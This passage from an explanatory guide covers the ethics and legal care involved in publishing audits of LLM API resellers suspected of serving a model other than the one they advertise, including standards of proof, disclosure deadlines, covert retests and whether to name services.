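In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that an allegation is more likely true than not. One flag from a good test may barely meet that standard, since nearly half the endpoints flagged in the opening section's example met their advertised specifications. An auditor should therefore finish the retests described earlier, preferably with a second team, before accusing anyone.

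The evidence also has to hold up in a dispute. The Taiwanese article points out that US courts require anyone presenting a computer system's output to describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. That is difficult if nobody knows which model produced an answer. Besides keeping the full records, the auditor can deposit a hash of them with a third party before contacting the seller. The seller then can't plausibly claim that the auditor altered the answers afterwards.

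An auditor should publish only claims that the test supports. In the earlier 840-request example, the auditor could write that an endpoint gave 65 unusual answers where the advertised model would give about 42, and that chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. The auditor should add the dates, the reference and the explanations that remain possible. "The host defrauded its customers" is a claim about intent, which answers alone almost never establish, and publishing it risks a libel suit. Truth is a defence, but the auditor may have to pay lawyers to prove it. English law gives some protection by requiring a company that sues to show serious financial loss.

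Before publishing, the auditor should send the seller the method, the affected dates and enough examples to investigate, with a fixed deadline of perhaps two weeks. The seller may have an innocent explanation, or may not reply. A longer delay makes sense if publication would expose customers to harm, as with the shared caching that Gu and colleagues reported to providers.

Advance notice is useful when a test is meant to help a host find its own mistakes, as with Moonshot's verifiers, but a test for cheating has to stay covert until the auditor has collected the answers. After receiving the findings, the host can still quietly repair the service and tell reporters that the problem doesn't exist. By running a second covert round shortly after sending the findings, the auditor could document the repair and report both results.

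Auditors also have to decide whether to name the services. The shadow API study replaced names with letters, and GateScope partly masked each gateway's name. Hiding names limits the damage from a false accusation and the risk of a lawsuit, but it also keeps customers from identifying and leaving a bad service, and it spreads suspicion to good ones. A reader who learns that 7 of 28 unnamed endpoints failed can only assume that each has a 25 percent chance of having failed. Because GateScope kept the first and last letters of each name, readers could also blame an innocent gateway with a similar name.

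The decision to name an endpoint can depend on the strength of its result. An endpoint that differs from the reference on nearly half the questions in two separate rounds, and whose owner has had a chance to explain, should be named, because customers are still paying for it. One that barely crosses the threshold should stay anonymous until someone has tested it again. The auditor should set the dividing line before seeing the results, because otherwise a company may stay anonymous only because it can afford expensive lawyers.
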